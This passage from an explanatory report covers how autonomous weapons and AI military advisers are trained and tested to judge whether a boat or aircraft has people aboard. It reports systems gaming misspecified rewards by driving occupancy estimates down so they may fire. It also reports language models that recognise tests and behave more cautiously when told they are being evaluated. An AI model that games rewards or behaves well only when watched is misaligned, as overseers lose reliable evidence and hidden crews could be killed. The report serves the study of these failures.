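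Recording more hours helps less than it seems to. A camera that takes one picture a minute of the drone boat on its 1,200-hour patrol produces 72,000 pictures, but only 120 show someone on board. All 120 come from one rescue, with the same people, sea and light, so they are closer to one example than to 120.

Poor labels can also train the network to make mistakes. If annotators mark every picture without a visible person as "uncrewed", the network learns to report an empty boat whenever its view is poor. If they label by boat type, the rescue pictures also get marked "uncrewed". The labels have to record whether anyone was on board, even when nobody is visible, and the network then has to learn that some pictures don't show enough to tell.

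Staged examples can also add misleading clues. If every volunteer wears an orange life jacket, the network may learn to detect life jackets rather than people.

### Putting unequal costs into training

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. A standard loss for a yes-or-no question treats both errors alike. Engineers can make missing a person more expensive by adding a weight, w:

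loss = −[w × y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if someone is on board and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the network reports. If the true chance for objects that look a certain way is q, the network minimises its average loss by reporting:

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

When w is 1, this equals q, the true chance. When w is 100 and the true chance is 1%, the network outputs about 50%. The higher weight makes the network more cautious, but its output should no longer be read as a literal probability.

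This causes trouble if the decision rule applies the cost ratio again. When killing a person is 100 times as bad as letting an attacker through, the rule permits firing if the true chance that a person is present is below about 1%. A weapon that applied the 1% limit to the weighted output would fire only when the true chance was below about 0.01%. One team could add the weight and another the limit, each unaware of the other's work, and the weapon would let through many attackers it should have stopped. It is cleaner to train the network to estimate the true chance and leave the costs to the decision rule. Weighting can still help a network learn from rare examples, as long as engineers convert its output back afterwards.

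### Learning to abstain

Computer scientists call a system that may decline to answer a selective classifier. C. K. Chow of IBM worked out the basic theory in 1970. When the two errors have different costs, the theory yields the three findings directly. If H and M are again the harms of killing someone and of letting an attacker through, and A is the cost of answering "unknown", including the delay and the operator's time, the system should report:

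- uncrewed if p is below A/H
- crewed if p is above 1 − A/M
- unknown in between

If H is 100, M is 1 and A is 0.2, the system reports "uncrewed" when the probability that a human is present is below 0.2%, "crewed" when it is above 80%, and "unknown" in between. When delay is more harmful, A is higher and the "unknown" range is narrower. The range disappears once A reaches about 0.99.

Coverage is the share of cases a selective classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Lower coverage usually means lower risk, because the system drops the cases it is least sure of. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that a network classifying everyday photographs could answer almost 60% of the time with a guaranteed error rate of 2%, counting an answer as right if the true label was among its top five guesses.

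A falling error rate doesn't necessarily protect the people at risk, as this invented example shows.

| Coverage | Objects answered | Errors | Selective risk | Errors with someone on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 6 |
| 80% | 800 | 16 | 2% | 5 |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 4 |

Abstaining on half the objects removes 45 of the 50 errors but only two of the six that could kill someone. The other four errors involve people on boats of a type that is nearly always empty. The system's confidence scores for those boats are high, so it does not abstain. Erik Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in real data in 2021, when abstention improved average accuracy but sometimes reduced accuracy for groups in which the usual correlations did not hold. Engineers should therefore measure risk separately for occupied platforms, and for occupied platforms of usually empty types.

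### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

Some systems learn from rewards for their actions instead of from labelled examples, and a small mistake in the reward can undo the restraint it was meant to teach.

One mistake is to score reported probabilities by their plain distance from the truth, because a system then does best by reporting zero whenever the chance that someone is present is below half. If there is a 30% chance that someone is on board, a system that reports 30% has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42, while one that reports zero averages only 0.30. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, fixes the problem because the average penalty is then lowest when the system reports the true chance.

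Another mistake is to penalise only the deaths that are discovered. If the penalty for killing a person is 100 times the reward for stopping an attacker, but investigators discover only one death in ten, the average penalty per death is only ten times the reward. The system's firing limit then rises from about 1% to about 9%. This fault is realistic in wartime because investigators rarely inspect boats that sink far from shore.

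The reward can also make the probability estimate useless. If a system may fire only when it reports less than a 0.5% chance that a person is on board, and it is rewarded for destroying attackers, training can push its estimates below 0.5% even when the evidence points to a higher chance. To avoid this, engineers can train the occupancy estimator separately, score it on every object, including those the weapon did not fire at, and give it no reward for hits.

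A reward that favors caution too strongly produces the opposite failure. If errors are heavily penalized and "unknown" is not penalized at all, a system scores best by always answering "unknown", and it will never make an error in any test. Requiring a fixed coverage, say 80%, works poorly because the system must then answer 80% of the time even in thick fog. A realistic penalty for each "unknown" works better because it lets coverage fall when visibility is poor.

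### Language models as military advisers

Armed forces are also adopting large language models to suggest courses of action to commanders. These models don't aim weapons in the studies below, but advice about what to strike can put a crewed platform on a target list before any sensor detects it.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model played all six anonymous nations, which took turns for 14 rounds. Each nation chose three actions per round from a menu of 30. Half of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, ten in each of three regions.

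| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The average expected civilian deaths from a strike on a dual-use or civilian site also rose as the simulations went on, from 16.5 in the first four rounds to 27.7 in the last five.

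A simulation allows up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 used less than 2% of them on civilian sites. That is still alarming, because the menu named the targets plainly, so choosing "civilian hospital" was not a misidentification. The ranking of the models is less certain, because only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant. Drinkall also acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human group for comparison.

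The study provides almost no evidence about uncertain human presence, because it didn't simulate uncertain information and assigned expected deaths only to civilian and dual-use sites. Striking a naval vessel or an airbase added no expected deaths to the score, however many sailors or pilots were there, so a crewed frigate would have counted the same as an empty drone boat.

Two benchmarks from 2026 come somewhat closer. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the situations that tested it, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31%. Compressing that small model to a quarter of its usual numerical precision, which saves memory, cut its compliance to 7.5%. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised compliance by an average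 of 3.8 percentage points among the five that could do so.

Li and colleagues then deleted parts of each scenario. Claude's score for decision quality, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 with full information to 0.74 when 40% was missing and 0.52 when 60% was missing. Replacing 40% of the information with contradictory reports lowered the score more than deleting it, to 0.48. When information was missing, models didn't consistently become cautious or ask for more. If a scenario no longer mentioned nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, they often just compared the troop numbers.

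This is the most relevant finding for a platform whose occupancy is unknown, because the model treated missing information about people as if there were no people. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the scoring gave points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own side, but none for asking a question. An adviser who sensibly replied "find out where the civilians are first" could have scored badly. Three of the nine models, including the highest-scoring one, also served as judges, although their judgements mostly agreed with those of human experts on a sample of 27 scenarios.

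*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules, including a category on positive identification and hostile intent. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. A model that knows a target needs positive identification may still fail to notice that nobody has identified it. The benchmark also counts any refusal to choose an option as a failure. That is fair for questions with an answer in the rulebook, but a developer who trained a model to do well on them would also be teaching it that an answer always exists.

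A better test, which none of these three studies tried, would present the same boat or aircraft several times and change only the evidence about who is on board. A good adviser would change its recommendation when a passenger appeared. If the scenario didn't mention a passenger, it would ask whether there was one.

### Three thousand trials for one in a thousand

Testers who see no errors can still work out how bad a system might be. If it wrongly judges an occupied platform to be empty with probability p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

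(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one error occurs in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 0.16%, and testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 0.1%. They can't fix the fault and repeat only the failed trial, because the repaired system is a new one and the old trials no longer count in full.

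Each of those trials needs a person on board. A test with 3,000 objects, 5% of them occupied, contains only 150 relevant trials, and passing them all shows only that the error rate is below 2%. Staging 3,000 occupied passes at 20 a day would take 150 days.

Trials are also rarely independent. Suppose testers collect 3,000 images by taking 100 on each of 30 flights, and the correlation between errors on the same flight is 0.5. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, each flight counts as about two independent trials, so the total is about 60 and the bound is 5% instead of 0.1%. The numbers of flights, crews, days and places are therefore more important to report than the number of images.

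Simulation can produce millions of trials cheaply, and it is good for checking whether the software follows its rules, rehearsing dangerous situations and catching old faults that return after an update. But all its trials share one set of assumptions. If the simulated boats never carry rescued pilots, even a million runs won't test how the system treats them. Past accidents involved conditions that a designer might not have thought to simulate. In one, an Iranian radar was misaligned by 107 degrees. In another, a new shift on an American cruiser didn't know that the ship's identification equipment was faulty.

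### What to put in the test

The rule of three applies only to cases like those tested, so the choice of scenarios matters as much as their number.

| Scenario | What it reveals | Acceptable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted aircraft of a type missing from the training data | Whether the system forces new types into familiar labels | Crewed or unknown |
| The same optionally crewed boat, empty and with someone lying on deck | Whether it recognises people or only boats | Never uncrewed when someone is there |
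| Piloted aircraft with a failed transponder | Whether it treats silence as evidence | Crewed or unknown |
| Drone flying close to an ultralight | Whether the finding stays with the right object | Uncrewed for the drone only |
| Boat that picks someone up while under observation | Whether old findings expire | A change to crewed or unknown |
| Link failure during tracking | Whether the weapon gains authority | No new permission to fire |
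| Missiles and small drones | Whether it ever commits itself | Uncrewed, most of the time |

The last row detects a system that always answers "unknown". Each of the other rows needs its own count, because an average over 2,900 easy airliners and 100 hard ultralights would look reassuring even if the system often failed on the ultralights. Even with no errors on those 100 ultralights, the upper bound on the error rate for ultralights is still 3%.

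A test set should also cover different base rates of crewed aircraft. Suppose a system passes its 3,000 trials, and its true error rate is one occupied aircraft in 1,000 labelled "uncrewed", while it recognises 95% of uncrewed ones. On the civil air route described earlier, where 95% of objects are crewed, about 2% of the objects it labels "uncrewed" would still have people on board. Over the front line, the figure would be about 0.006%, so the system could deserve approval there but not on the air route.

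Engineers could run some occupied trials at almost no cost by testing the software on ordinary civil air traffic, with no weapon attached, and comparing its findings with scheduled flights that certainly have people on board. A busy region might supply thousands of these trials in a day. But airliners are the easy cases, so good results on them would be weak evidence that the software could recognize a pilot in an unregistered ultralight.

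### What the directive and Article 36 require

The US Department of Defense directive requires hardware and software checks, as well as realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. Testers must check that a system's safety features still work after any changes to it, including when machine learning alters how it operates. The directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a number of trials, so an official could approve a system after 100 trials or 10,000.

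The directive also doesn't clearly treat killing a hidden pilot as a failure to avoid. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's definition of an unintended engagement, which covers damage to "persons or objects that human operators did not intend to be the targets". If an operator attacks an aircraft that looks like a drone and kills the pilot, the operator meant to hit the aircraft but not the person. Testers could read the definition as covering that case, or they could classify the attack as a hit on the intended target and have no reason to count it as an unintended engagement.

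Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but Pentagon rules have required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s. The ICRC argues that reviewers can only make this determination if they can understand and predict how the weapon will behave in normal or expected use. It also argues that a change affecting how the weapon selects or attacks targets calls for a new review.

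A weapon meant for enemy fighter aircraft could pass such a review without any occupancy test, because their pilots are generally lawful targets. For other weapons, a reviewer could reasonably include civilians in light aircraft and, since the rescues off Oman, passengers on drone boats in the expected circumstances. The reviewer could then approve the weapon with conditions, such as use only in airspace closed to civil traffic. Devitt hopes to make these reviews more systematic by asking what information a weapon needs before it acts and what it should do when uncertainty remains. The three findings and their expiry times would give a reviewer specific items to examine.

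Both procedures fit badly with software that changes every few weeks. If each update needed 3,000 new occupied trials, testing would never keep up, so testers will be tempted to reuse old cases that the developers already know. There is also pressure to move faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance to reform its lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons. These are the weapons most likely to encounter an ultralight in a sky full of drones. Paperwork can be cut without harm, but fewer trials would weaken the only evidence that these weapons can distinguish an ultralight from a drone.

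*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered yearly reviews of the directive after the first update. Each review gives the Pentagon an opportunity to add a required error rate for occupied platforms.

### Models that notice the test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it will in use, which has become doubtful for language models. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones, though less reliably than people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts, found that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes safety testing before release less reliable.

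An experiment on decisions about war shows how much this could matter. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", which lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell.

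The models' priorities also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and it isn't clear that they gave more weight to civilian deaths. Military deaths also counted for less relative to the other factors, which suggests that a model may not give more weight to an enemy crew even when it is behaving as well as it can.

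Chupilkin told the models that they were being tested, so the experiment shows what could happen if a model recognised a test, but not that the models would have noticed by themselves. A model that recognised a test could recommend sparing a boat that might have people on board, but recommend sinking the same boat in a real operation.

A small radar classifier can perform better in tests without recognizing them as tests, because it has learned features of the test range. In both cases, testers can look for the problem by hiding some tests among ordinary work and comparing the results with those from obvious tests. Once the system is in service, they can also check whether it answers "uncrewed" more often than it did in testing under similar conditions. A sharp rise would be a reason to suspend its authority to fire until someone had checked who was on board.
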